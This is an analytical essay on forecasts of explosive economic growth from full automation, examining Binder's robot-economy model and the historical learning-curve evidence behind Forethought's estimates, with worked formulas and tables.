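All these rates assume that owners reinvest everything. If they reinvest half, Binder finds that output and the flow of goods to consumers both double every 20 months. He thinks competition would push reinvestment higher. If two countries start at the same size and could each grow at 80% a year by reinvesting everything, one that does so produces more than twice as much after two years as one that reinvests half.

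### The slow start

Today's economy resembles the badly balanced two-industry example. It makes many consumer goods and services but little of the machinery needed to make more machinery. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the fastest way to move from the current mix of industries to the fastest-growing mix. It divides the economy into 71 broad industries and imagines a planner who keeps household consumption at its present level.

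Output of machinery and metals could double within months, because both start so small. Electricity takes much longer, since it is already a large industry and new power stations need a lot of capital. Electricity output could double in 2.4 years at best, with factories running round the clock and no construction delays. With realistic delays, this would take about four years. With half-year delays and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second only 2.3, as the economy approaches the mix that allows the fastest growth.

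The planner can't do much to shorten the wait. Scrapping shops and offices for parts saves a few months at most, because people still use most existing buildings and the surplus is largely housing. Investing a larger share of output helps only up to about 70%, because past that point the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster.

Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive during this period before they become cheaper, as investors bid against one another for machinery and construction workers. Factories might even hire more people for a time. His model of recipes has no equivalent of GATE's adjustment cost, so it captures the shortage as a delay rather than a higher price. An experience curve fitted to prices during the boom could show no learning even if factories were becoming more efficient.

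### Why Binder holds technology fixed

Economists usually expect growth in the richest countries to depend on new ideas. Binder wants to show that an economy able to build its own workers can grow without new ideas. Keeping production methods as they were in 2017 also lets him use measured quantities instead of guesses about future inventions.

The omitted effects would mostly speed up growth. Larger volumes would cut costs, and AI researchers would presumably invent better methods. Existing methods also suit a robot economy poorly, because firms chose them when labour was expensive. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much faster growth could be with methods that already exist or once did. Doing without offices, payroll systems and drivers' cabs would alone allow growth of 88% a year if construction crews worked as fast as the best do now. Running average factories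 more like the best ones would add a little. Cheaper, less durable equipment would add more, because a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year. Firms could also use more robots and fewer specialised machines.

After these changes, Binder's central estimate is growth of 100% to 200% a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. He is confident about removing offices but much less confident about durability, where the savings depend on engineering details he hasn't studied.

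According to input-output tables, American production methods from 1947 would allow more than twice the growth rate of those from 2017 if labour were free. Over those seventy years, manufacturers mostly replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also increased the capital needed for each unit of output. For example, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little equipment would suit a robot economy better than a 2017 mill with five workers and a lot of equipment.

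This makes it harder to apply an experience curve to a robot economy. Labor savings that halve a factory's unit cost when people do the work are worth much less when cheap robots do it. Growth speeds up in proportion to falling costs only if the savings include the machinery, buildings and materials that limit expansion.

Construction delays also weaken the link between costs and growth. In Binder's simplest example, capital would grow at rate a if every new machine started work immediately. With a delay of τ years, it grows at the rate g that solves

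g = a × e^(−gτ)

If a is 70% and the delay is six months, growth is 54%. Halving the cost of new capital doubles a but raises growth only to about 90%, and a tenfold fall in cost makes growth only about four times faster. Forethought's rule that the growth rate doubles each time costs halve therefore works only while doubling times are long compared with construction delays, or if those delays shrink as well.

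### Objections

One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought that making enough advanced chips would probably be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that more investment can make up for long lead times. The reader doubted that money could speed up such a complicated industry that much. Binder accepted that his figures could hide a bottleneck inside a broader industry. This is likely, because they give chip factories the same capital ratio as other electronics makers. GATE's default penalty for doubling the world's computing power in a year is tenfold, so Binder's tenfold test gives a rough idea of the damage from a chip bottleneck. The test overstates the damage from chips alone because it also raises robot costs.

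Another reader had estimated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. Binder's metal-by-metal estimates cover copper, nickel and rare earths, but not gold or silver. Electronics makers would use less gold as its price rose, but he hasn't calculated how much that would help.

Others asked who would buy so much output. One reply was that factories can keep supplying one another, as they would in an arms race. Binder argues that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is enough demand for more than three doublings of output.

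Economists more often object that some tasks will resist automation and hold back the rest. The essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) discusses Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti's model of these "weak links", in which output is only 4% higher by 2040. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. His answer works if most people can learn the remaining task. If that task takes years of training, as maintaining chip-making equipment does, growth could stall much earlier.

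The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect rapid progress in AI but consider growth above 10% a year "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4% or 5% is more reasonable. They forecast GDP, whereas Binder forecasts physical output and doesn't convert it to GDP, because automation would upend the prices used in GDP. He also gives no date for full automation. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation won't happen, which may be right but is a claim about technology.

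His slower transition scenarios are also closer to the economists' figures than annual doubling is. With 30% of output reinvested and one-year construction delays, electricity production takes almost seven years to double, growing about 10% a year on average. Saving matters a great deal in other models too. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* describes work by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which the gap between the two growth rates comes entirely from how saving responds to automation.

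Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an episode of Forethought's podcast. The person who reposted the episode on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible but had said very little about how likely it is. This is a fair criticism of the calculation, which assumes full automation and a willingness to reinvest. Binder defends the second assumption by arguing that if one country restricted robots, another could allow them and grow vastly richer within a few years.

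## What the historical figures measure

Binder needs no learning rate, because production methods in his model never change. The other modellers need one, or an equivalent for research, and took it from data that economists and engineers had collected for other purposes. Forethought's range of one to five doublings per halving of cost combines three kinds of evidence: how the prices of manufactured goods vary with the quantity made, the growth of research effort, and one investment firm's curve for robots. These measure different things, and none directly measures how much machinery it takes to build more machinery.

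### Prices and output for 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) gathered yearly cost and output figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They accepted any published series with at least ten years of unbroken data in the same unit, and sorted the technologies into chemicals, hardware, energy and other products. Forethought took four rows of its table from a supplement to that paper.

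Lafond and colleagues later estimated learning exponents for 51 products, mostly from the same database. The table shows some of them. The last column is the growth rate of each product's cumulative output times the length of its record.

| Product | Learning exponent b | Learning rate | Doublings to halve cost | Doublings of output in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isopropyl alcohol | 1.68 | 69% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
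| Hard disks | 0.91 | 47% | 1.1 | 16 |
| Transistors | 0.85 | 44% | 1.2 | 31 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 0.68 | 38% | 1.5 | 33 |
| Solar modules | 0.38 | 23% | 2.6 | 18 |
| Laser diodes | 0.27 | 17% | 3.7 | 13 |
| Primary aluminium | 0.21 | 13% | 4.9 | 5 |
| Polystyrene | 0.16 | 11% | 6.1 | 7 |
| Wind turbines | 0.07 | 5% | 14 | 9 |

Of the 51 exponents, 41 fall inside Forethought's range, seven are steeper and three are shallower. The median product's cost halves after about 1.7 doublings, compared with three for Forethought's middle value.

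The seven steepest figures are probably an artefact. They all belong to products whose cumulative output grew by less than 6% a year, and at such slow growth the estimated learning rate depends heavily on how much the industry had made before the records begin. Suppose output of a chemical starts at 100 tonnes a year and grows 2% a year, and the price halves over 20 years. If experience is counted from the first recorded year, cumulative output grows 26-fold, or 4.7 doublings, and the learning rate is 14%. Lafond and colleagues instead assume that output had always grown at the recorded rate, so producers had already made 5,000 tonnes. Cumulative output then grows by only 49%, and the same price history gives a learning rate of 70%. They apply this correction to every product and describe it as largely untested.

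Fast-growing products are less sensitive to the correction and resemble robots more closely. Cumulative output grew by more than 20% a year for 13 of the 51 products. Their median is 2.6 doublings, the same as for solar modules, which is decent support for a middle value near three.

The evidence for extending the curve a long way is much weaker. About half of the series cover roughly two doublings of cumulative output or fewer, and only five cover more than ten. Going from 100,000 robots to 10^14, as Forethought does, takes thirty doublings. Only the records for transistors and DRAM are that long, and both products learned much faster than the median case assumes.

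The products also had to succeed to get into the data. Lafond and colleagues started from technologies whose costs had fallen significantly, then kept only those with growing output. Many of the series are chemicals from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, a firm that promoted the experience curve. Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias, and they think the early estimates of around 20% for aircraft were almost certainly biased too. The number of products with flat prices that never reached the literature is unknown.

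### ARK Invest's robot curve

The only row on robots in Forethought's table is the hardest to check, because ARK Invest doesn't provide the data behind its 50% learning rate. None of the thirteen fast-growing products had a learning rate that high, though hard disks came close at 47%.

Slow growth in output could explain such a steep curve. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double. If cumulative output doubled about as slowly, ARK's curve amounts to a price fall of roughly 11% a year. Motors, sensors and computer chips could have become that much cheaper because other industries were buying them, and the whole fall would appear on a robot curve as the effect of a single doubling of robot output.

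Forethought guesses that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, which raises the same problem. With the stock doubling every six years, that would be 0.2 to 0.7 doublings of output per doubling of efficiency, steeper than anything in Forethought's range. Efficiency may include better performance as well as lower cost, and the comparison mixes humanoids with industrial arms. Still, if robots have recently improved that fast, most of the improvement can't have come from making more robots.

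### The entry of 0.2 for Moore's law

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, asked whether a constant number of researchers can keep a technology improving at a constant rate. They found that it can't. Keeping up the famous doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Their equation has the same form as GATE's rule for research, without the allowance for crowding:

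growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

where A is the level of technology, S is the effective number of researchers and α is a constant. The exponent β does the same job as GATE's φ, so steady growth in A requires S to grow β times as fast. For Moore's law, their 2017 working paper takes the 7% annual fall in research productivity (the growth rate of A divided by S), divides it by 35% annual growth in chip density and gets 0.2. To keep density growing steadily, research effort had to rise by about 7% a year to make up for that fall.

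The 0.2 is therefore the number of doublings of research effort needed for each doubling of density, the inverse of Davidson's five. The calculation doesn't use the number of chips made or their cost.

Forethought's table gives 0.2 for transistors as the number of output doublings per halving of cost, but that figure is based on research effort. Price and output data give 1.2 output doublings per halving. At that rate, ten doublings of output would make a transistor about 360 times cheaper, compared with 10^15 times cheaper at 0.2. The two figures differ so much because one divides progress by growth in research effort and the other divides similar progress by growth in cumulative output. Research effort grew by only 7% a year, while the cumulative output of transistors grew by 58%.

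Forethought discards Moore's law as an outlier, so this error has little effect. Its middle value of three has the same origin, however. The entry for the aggregate economy is also a β, which the working paper puts at 3.4 because research productivity fell by about 5% a year while total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by 1.5%. A figure based on output would be lower. If cumulative output grew by 3% a year, it doubled twice for each doubling of total factor productivity. Research grew faster than output in the economy as a whole but slower than output in chips, so using research in place of output understates the economy's learning rate and overstates that of chips.

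The farming row has the same basis. The working paper estimates β in two ways for each of four crops, and seven of the eight results lie between 2.5 and 7.2. The eighth, for cotton, is −0.9, which means research was becoming more productive. Forethought's row runs from 2 to 10. The paper also gives figures of about 1 to 2 for American companies, but those mostly track the growth of sales or employment, so they can't be used to estimate costs.

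This weakens Forethought's median case less than it might have, because data on solar panels and other fast-growing products independently give about 2.6. But the research figures measure something different from the price data, so they can't count as separate confirmation. The two agree only if research on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does.

### Learning within one chip generation

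Wright's original observation was narrower than the modern use of his law. He considered only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design, not gains from new designs, according to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016).

The closest equivalent for chips is a single generation of memory, from the first wafers until a denser chip replaces it. In a 1994 paper, Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow studied seven generations of DRAM made between 1974 and 1992. On average, costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, which halves them after 3.1 doublings. A company learned about three times as much from making another chip itself as from a competitor making one, and little of the learning carried over to the next generation.

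That is much slower than the 38% in the long DRAM record. The difference comes largely from the unit of output used in each series. Cumulative output in the long record rose about eight-billion-fold in 37 years, far more than the number of memory chips could have, so the unit must be storage capacity. A chip that stores four times as much counts as four times the output, even if the factory processes the same number of wafers.

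Suppose a company makes a billion chips that each store one megabit, then a billion four-megabit chips at the same cost per chip. Its cumulative output in megabits grows from one billion to five billion, or 2.3 doublings, and the cost per megabit falls by 75%. An analyst would calculate a learning exponent of 0.86, almost exactly the figure for transistors, even though the factory got no better at making chips and all of the progress came from the research behind the denser design.

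A learning rate of about 20%, like Irwin and Klenow's, is therefore appropriate for estimating how much cheaper a given AI chip gets as factories make more of it. The steeper long-run figures already include the effect of new designs, so combining a 40% learning rate with Davidson's return to research would count most of the progress in chips twice.

### Output or the passage of time

Research is only one alternative to output as an explanation for falling costs. The simplest is that costs fall at a fixed rate each year, regardless of how much is produced. Economists call this a generalised Moore's law, and for most products it fits the historical data nearly as well as an experience curve does.

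Solar modules show why. Over 41 years they became 12.1% cheaper a year while cumulative output grew by 31.8% a year (both continuously compounded). Their price therefore halved every 5.7 years. Their cumulative output doubled every 2.2 years, so the price also halved every 2.6 doublings. Both sentences describe the same two straight lines on a logarithmic chart. Sahal noticed in 1979 that if cost and cumulative output both change at steady rates, an experience curve follows automatically:

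b = annual rate of cost decline / annual growth rate of cumulative output

Nagy and colleagues found that this holds closely across their 62 technologies, because output of nearly all of them grew roughly exponentially. They also tested each rule's forecasts by fitting it to the data up to an earlier year and comparing its predictions with what happened later. The experience curve did best, with the time trend not far behind. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between products as between rules.

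Lafond and colleagues repeated the exercise by fitting year-to-year changes instead of levels, and found only a slight advantage for the experience curve, mostly in the few forecasts that looked furthest ahead. Two quantities that both trend steadily will correlate even if neither affects the other, and the usual method showed signs of this in about half of their cases. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, had already shown that the time trend alone predicts costs well enough for a forecaster to calculate in advance how large the errors are likely to be.

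Cumulative output is also weak evidence because it adds up decades of production, which smooths out booms and slumps. Annual growth in the output of monochrome televisions typically varied by 37 percentage points, but growth in the cumulative total varied by only nine. There were therefore few periods when the two rules predicted noticeably different prices.

An industrial explosion would create such a moment. The table takes past rates and supposes that cumulative output starts to double every year.

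| Product | Past fall in cost per year | Past growth in cumulative output per year | Ten-year fall in cost if it depends on time | Ten-year fall in cost if it depends on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM | 45% | 63% | 86-fold | 110-fold |
| Transistors | 50% | 58% | 145-fold | 360-fold |
| Solar modules | 12% | 32% | 3.4-fold | 14-fold |
| Beer | 3.6% | 15% | 1.4-fold | 5-fold |
| Primary aluminium | 2.2% | 9% | 1.2-fold | 4-fold |

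The choice of rule hardly matters for memory chips, because their output has nearly doubled every year for decades. For aluminium, it determines whether a decade of explosive growth makes the metal 20% or 75% cheaper. Robots, factories and power stations contain a lot of ordinary materials like aluminium, so the uncertainty is greatest for the goods that Binder finds matter most.

Nagy and colleagues discuss a milder version of this test, in which the output of solar panels suddenly grows faster. They say their database has too few products with uneven growth to settle it. They lean towards the experience curve for long horizons, because information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods, which a fixed annual rate can't explain. Lafond and colleagues, however, cite research on technologies whose costs kept falling exponentially even though experience, measured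 by patents, did not grow exponentially.

In *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2014), the economist William Nordhaus argues that a fitted learning rate will usually be too high, because it includes progress that would have happened without the added production. Falling prices also increase sales, which raises the fitted rate further.

A simple example shows the size of the bias. Suppose a product gets 3% cheaper each year because of progress elsewhere, and producers learn nothing from making it. If sales would grow by 5% a year at a constant price, and each 1% price cut adds another 1%, output grows by 8% a year. Dividing 3 by 8 gives an exponent of 0.375, or a learning rate of 23%, the same rate as measured for solar panels. A forecaster who used that rate and expected output to double every year would predict a 13-fold fall in cost over ten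 years, when the true fall would be 26%.

Nordhaus proposed fitting learning and outside progress together. Nagy and colleagues tried his combined formula and dropped it because it matched past data well but made large, erratic forecasting errors. The formula had too many free parameters for such smooth data. Their result supports his complaint that the two effects are hard to separate, and it means that adding a time trend to the regression is not enough to fix the problem.

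American production in the Second World War helps separate the effect of production experience on costs from other explanations. The government ordered aircraft, ships and guns according to military need, so low prices did not cause high output. Output also rose and fell quickly, so it did not follow a steady trend over time. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) used a large wartime dataset and found that production experience and outside progress contributed roughly equally to falling costs.

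If the same split applied to solar modules, half of the 12.1% annual fall would continue regardless of output and the other half would scale with it. Costs would then fall about sevenfold over ten years of annual doubling, between the 3.4-fold and 14-fold falls in the table. This is a sensible central guess for goods whose output has been growing at ordinary rates. The war was an unusual period, though, because managers were converting plants that had been making something else, and some of the gains came from measures that robots don't need, such as reducing absenteeism.

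Nagy and colleagues also tested a rule in which cost depends only on the current year's output. It forecast worse over short periods but not much worse overall, which suggests that economies of scale account for a good part of what learning curves measure. When output grows exponentially, annual and cumulative output grow at the same rate, so a fitted exponent includes the effects of both scale and experience. A robot economy would gain from scale while it moved from workshops to full-sized plants. Those savings would largely stop once it was building more plants of the same size, although cumulative output would still be doubling.

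### How wrong a correct curve can be

Suppose costs really do follow an experience curve. The forecast can still miss, because the exponent comes from a limited number of noisy years. Lafond and colleagues derive the expected squared error of a forecast, with costs in logarithms:

expected squared error = σ² × (τ + G² / P)

Here σ is the size of the random yearly changes in cost, τ is the number of years ahead, G is the total future growth in the logarithm of cumulative output, and P is the sum of the squares of past yearly growth. The term with τ accounts for future random changes in cost. The term with G and P accounts for error in the estimated exponent, and it grows with the square of how far the forecast extrapolates.

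Solar modules have one of the best records available, with σ of about 0.145 and 40 yearly changes. By the formula, their exponent is 0.38 with a standard error of about 0.07, so the learning rate probably lies between 20% and 27%. That range makes little difference over two or three doublings. Over thirty doublings, an exponent of 0.38 implies that costs fall about 2,600-fold, and the range within one standard error is 660-fold to 10,000-fold. With only ten years of data, which is still more than exists for humanoid robots, the range would be about 170-fold to 40,000-fold.

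Even this is optimistic for a robot forecast, since the formula assumes that the forecaster knows future output exactly and that the exponent never changes. From data ending in 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected that electricity from household solar panels would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with a typical error range of 0.4 to 11 cents. That is a factor of about five in each direction, even for a technology with a long record and a fairly steady trend.

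### From prices to machine-time

The growth of a robot economy is limited by how much equipment, material and robot work it takes to make another unit of capacity, but most of the data are prices. Lafond and colleagues would have preferred production costs but often couldn't get them, and they note that prices and costs diverge whenever companies set prices strategically.

Falling profit margins can produce a learning curve in prices even if production costs stay the same. Suppose the first robots cost $50,000 to make and sell for $100,000 because their maker has no competitors. Three doublings later, rivals have pushed the price down to $50,000, and production costs $40,000. The learning rate is 21% when measured by price but only 7% when measured by production cost. If a company instead sells its first units at a loss to win customers, prices then fall more slowly than costs, and the price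 curve understates the learning.

Shortages also distort prices. Nagy and colleagues mention that solar power became more expensive in the years before their study, partly because materials cost more, though the industry expected the long-term decline in price to resume. The early shortage of machinery that Binder expects would have the same effect on a larger scale.

Adjusting for inflation also distorts the figures, because it compares each product with the average of everything else people buy, and producers of that average basket also become more efficient. At the working paper's rate of 1.5% a year, a product whose real price never changes still takes 1.5% less labour and capital to make each year. Real prices therefore understate input savings, and the error is proportionally larger for products that improve slowly. Adding 1.5 points changes little for solar panels, whose price falls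 12.1% a year, but it raises aluminium's annual decline from 2.2% to 3.7%, which would make its learning exponent considerably larger.

Past cost declines include savings on wages, which a fully automated economy couldn't make again. The database records a single price or cost for each unit, with no split between wages, machinery and materials, so it can't be used to work out how much of the past decline would carry over to such an economy. The 20% learning rate usually quoted for Wright's aircraft is for the labour time needed to build each one.

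An example shows how much the split matters. A product costs $100, half of it wages and half machinery and materials. After three doublings of output, it costs $50, an overall learning rate of 21%. That rate is the same in every row below.

| Wages per unit after three doublings | Machinery and materials per unit after three doublings | Learning rate for machinery and materials | Doublings to halve their cost |
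|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $25 | 21% | 3 |
| $10 | $40 | 7% | 9 |
| $5 | $45 | 3% | 20 |
| $0 | $50 | 0% | never |

Labour-saving methods would still save money if robots did the work, since robot time also costs something. In Binder's central case, though, robots and chips add only about 8% to the cost of expanding the economy. A method that halves assembly time would cut the cost of the $100 product by 25% when people do the assembly, but by only about 4% when robots do. The example also simplifies the supply chain. The prices of machinery and materials include wages that other companies paid, so a full accounting would have to trace every part back to its raw materials.

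Binder's comparison of American industry in 1947 and 2017 comes closest to that accounting. With productivity growth of 1.5% a year, the labour and capital needed for a unit of output would have fallen by about 65% over those seventy years, yet a robot economy would grow more than twice as fast with the 1947 methods as with the 2017 ones. Forethought's middle value of three comes from this economy-wide productivity record, so the objection applies most strongly to that figure.

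If robots were cheap and machinery scarce, engineers would look for ways to save machinery, but the historical curves can't show how quickly they would find them. Chip factories give some reason to expect real progress. Equipment makes up a large part of their costs, and much of their learning raises the yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. When yield rises from 40% to 80%, the same machines produce twice as many working chips, whether people or robots run them.

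## How much the learning rate changes growth and doubling times

If machines take less machine time to build as factories make more of them, and the learning rate stays constant, a simple formula gives the growth of a robot economy. The learning rate has a very large effect in this formula, but several realistic corrections remove much of that effect.

### The acceleration formula

Let R be the stock of robots and other machinery, R0 its starting size and g0 its starting growth rate. If the stock is a fair stand-in for cumulative output, costs fall in proportion to (R/R0)^(−b). Growth speeds up as costs fall, so

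growth rate = g0 × (R/R0)^b

Each doubling of the stock multiplies the growth rate by 2^b and therefore takes 2^(−b) times as long as the doubling before it. Adding up the time spent at every size on the way gives

time to reach R = [1 − (R/R0)^(−b)] / (b × g0)

With b = 1/3 and a starting doubling time of one year (g0 = 0.69), the first doubling takes 0.89 years because growth speeds up along the way. Each later doubling takes 79% as long as the one before, so the second takes 0.71 years and the third 0.56. Because the times shrink by a constant factor, infinitely many doublings take a finite total time, equal to the duration of the first doubling divided by the learning rate. That total is 0.89 / 0.206, or 4.3 years, at which point the formula gives an infinite number of robots.

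The table uses a starting doubling time of one year throughout.

| Learning exponent b | Learning rate | Years to grow tenfold | Years to grow 1,000-fold | Years to grow a million-fold | Years until growth becomes unbounded | Doubling time after 1,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.3 | 10.0 | 19.9 | never | 1 year |
| 0.2 | 13% | 2.7 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 3 months |
| 1/3 | 21% | 2.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 5 weeks |
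| 0.5 | 29% | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 12 days |
| 1 | 50% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 9 hours |

The learning rate has a modest effect on early growth and a much larger effect later. Raising b from 0.2 to 1, the slow and fast ends of Forethought's range, halves the time for a tenfold expansion and cuts the time for a 1,000-fold expansion by almost three-quarters. With b = 1/3, the stock takes 3.9 years to grow 1,000-fold and only five more months to grow a billion-fold. The five-month figure is not credible, but most of the drama in forecasts of an industrial explosion comes from this late growth.

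Every entry measured in time is proportional to the starting doubling time. With b = 1/3, a 1,000-fold expansion takes 7.8 years if robots start by doubling every two years, which is longer than with b = 0.2 and a one-year starting doubling time. It takes almost 12 years if they start by doubling every three years, towards the slow end of Forethought's estimates. Denain and Rivière estimate that a surge in demand as strong as past wartime ones could make production of established robot types, such as industrial arms, double every 10 to 16 months. With those starting doubling times and b = 1/3, the expansion takes 3.2 to 5.2 years.

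*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026), a paper on why solar panels and similar mass-produced units spread so fast, puts typical learning rates at 5% to 30%. The 1,000-fold expansion takes 7.8 years at 5% and 2.7 years at 30%. The paper uses learning rates loosely in its solar example, where it says that a 20% rate, with production doubling about every three years, made panels 90% cheaper in a decade. At that pace production doubles about 3.3 times in ten years, which at a 20% learning rate would cut the price only by about half. A 90% fall would need a learning rate of about 50%, or some other cause.

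### Why growth never becomes infinite

Even a tiny positive b produces an infinite stock in finite time. This should raise doubts, because economists who study research find that progress in most industries does not accelerate by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines self-sustaining acceleration as growth that gets faster as technology improves while research labour stays fixed. This requires a 1% improvement in technology to raise the yearly amount of progress by more than 1%. The paper puts the increase well below 1% in traditional industries, from farming to semiconductors.

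The two results are compatible because an experience curve assumes that whatever lowers costs, including engineers, data and experiments, grows along with the robots. Suppose instead that a robot industry has a research team of constant size that has done ten years of work, and that costs halve with every three doublings of cumulative research. After ten more years, cumulative research has doubled once, so costs are 21% lower and growth is 26% faster. In the table, with the same exponent, growth becomes ten times faster in under four years. The acceleration therefore depends on AI researchers multiplying as fast as the robots. That is plausible if AI has already automated cognitive work, but it is an assumption of the formula.

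For growth to become infinite, the time machines need to build other machines must also shrink to zero. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord makes this argument about AI systems that design their successors. He shows that a vertical asymptote is impossible unless the generation time, which is the time taken to go once round the feedback loop, quickly approaches zero. He doubts that anyone working on such models expects a literal infinity. He thinks such a model can still be useful over a limited period, provided people remember that it must stop applying before the critical date.

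For robots, the generation time includes building a factory, equipping it and running it long enough to produce the machines for the next factory. If that time has a fixed minimum, growth can keep speeding up, but the stock of robots is finite at every date.

Ord's other main result, which matters more for forecasting, is that some kinds of growth are faster than exponential but never become infinite in a finite time, and at first they can look almost the same as growth that does. In the formula above, with b = 1/3, each doubling of the stock multiplies the growth rate by 1.26. Suppose instead that each doubling adds a fixed amount, 26% of the starting growth rate. After two doublings, growth is 1.59 times as fast under the first rule and 1.52 times under the second. About half of the historical cost series cover two doublings or fewer, so it would be hard to use them to distinguish the rules.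 After ten doublings, growth is ten times as fast under the first rule and 3.6 times under the second. A 1,000-fold expansion takes 3.9 years under the first rule and 4.9 under the second, and a billion-fold expansion takes 4.3 and 8.4 years respectively.

### When some goods learn slowly

The formula uses one exponent for everything a robot economy builds, but it is easy to calculate how much slow-learning goods delay growth. If builders need machines, buildings and power stations in fixed proportions, the cost of new capacity is the sum of its parts' costs. The time to expand by a given factor is then the average of the times in the table above, weighted by each part's initial share of the cost.

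Suppose 10% of capital learns at b = 1 and the other 90% at b = 0.1. After a 1,000-fold expansion, the fast-learning part costs a thousandth of what it did and the rest costs half. The total cost is 45% of its starting level, so growth is only 2.2 times as fast as at the start. The expansion takes 6.6 years.

| Make-up of new capital at the start | Growth after 1,000-fold expansion, as a multiple of the starting rate | Years to grow 1,000-fold |
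|---|---|---|
| All at b = 1/3 | 10 | 3.9 |
| 90% at b = 1/3, 10% never cheaper | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| 10% at b = 1, 90% at b = 0.1 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 50% at b = 1/3, 50% never cheaper | 1.8 | 6.9 |
| 7% at b = 1/3, 93% never cheaper | 1.07 | 9.5 |

Having a tenth of capital that never gets cheaper nearly halves the final growth rate. The even split is plausible, because construction makes up roughly half of the capital in the fastest-growing economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. If buildings, roads and foundations got no cheaper, rapid learning in everything else could at most nearly double the growth rate. The last row resembles an economy in which only robots and chips get cheaper, since they add about 8% to Binder's other costs of expansion.

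Substitution would soften these results. If builders could always shift towards whatever had become cheap, so that each type of capital kept the same share of spending, the combined exponent would be the average of the individual exponents, weighted by those shares. The mix of 10% at b = 1 and 90% at b = 0.1 would behave like a single good with b = 0.19, growth would end up 3.7 times as fast, and the expansion would take 5.5 years. Real economies probably lie between the two cases, since general-purpose robots can replace some specialised machines but not factory floors.

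### What counts as experience

Expanding 1,000-fold from Forethought's base of 100,000 humanoids to 100 million gives ten doublings of experience. A broader base gives fewer doublings, and the broadest reasonable base is all machinery. At $100,000 each, 100,000 humanoids are worth $10 billion, while American manufacturers alone hold $5.4 trillion of physical capital. The table compares three bases, measured at today's prices, for the same expansion from 100,000 robots to 100 million, with b = 1/3 and a one-year start.

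| Experience base | Doublings of experience | Growth at the end, as a multiple of the starting rate | Years to reach 100 million robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 humanoids | 10 | 10 | 3.9 |
| Ten million similar machines | 3.5 | 2.2 | 8.4 |
| American manufacturers' capital | 1.5 | 1.4 | 9.4 |
| No learning at all | – | 1 | 10.0 |

With the widest base, this stage of an industrial explosion looks almost the same as it would with no learning. But the wide base only delays acceleration. Once 100 million robots exist, they and the original machinery amount to $15 trillion, and a further 1,000-fold expansion adds more than nine doublings of experience in only about three years. The choice of base therefore determines whether growth accelerates while robots are still a small industry or after they have become a large part of the economy.

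The choice of starting base also changes forecasts of robot prices. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies solar power's 20% learning rate to a base of 100,000 humanoids and finds that the price falls by about 97.5% after 16.6 doublings, at about ten billion robots. A $100,000 robot would then cost $2,500. If the base is instead ten million similar machines, the price falls only to about $11,000 at ten billion robots.

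Neither base is right for every part. Software for walking and grasping starts from almost nothing and improves more with research than with production. Precision gears start from millions of units a year, and structural steel from a century of mass production. A careful forecaster would give each part its own base and exponent and add up the costs, as in the mixed-capital calculation. The parts with small bases will likely be a small share of the total cost within a few doublings, because they get cheaper fastest.

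### When costs stop falling

If costs fall along the learning curve until they reach a floor set by materials and energy, growth settles at a constant rate. With b = 1/3 and a floor at one-fifth of today's cost, costs reach the floor once the stock has grown 125-fold. A 1,000-fold expansion takes 4.1 years, compared with 3.9 without a floor, and a billion-fold expansion takes 8 years, compared with 4.3.

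A floor at half of today's cost has a larger effect. Cost reaches the floor after the stock has grown only eightfold, and the 1,000-fold expansion takes 5.6 years. The learning rate then matters little. Raising b from 0.2 to 1 shortens the expansion from 6.1 years to 5.2, compared with 5.4 to 1.4 without a floor. Knowing the floor would therefore help a forecaster more than knowing the learning rate.

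Binder estimates that existing and older methods could roughly double growth, and concludes in part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that they can't push the rate much higher. Halving the cost of capital would double growth, which suggests that half of today's cost is a reasonable floor for an economy that invents nothing. Better technology would lower that floor, by an amount nobody has measured.

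One reader of that post described a way to get below the floor. He had estimated that a machine shop able to copy itself would double its capital in about a year, much like Binder's economy, and that shrinking everything would speed this up the most. Many industrial processes run five times faster if the equipment is five times smaller, and he arrived at a doubling time of about five weeks. The small machines would later build full-sized ones. He acknowledged that ovens, electric motors and heat flow don't follow the rule. This is one engineer's rough estimate, but it shows why today's material costs are a poor limit for distant forecasts, even if they are a good guide to the next few doublings.

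### Delays and the cost of building quickly

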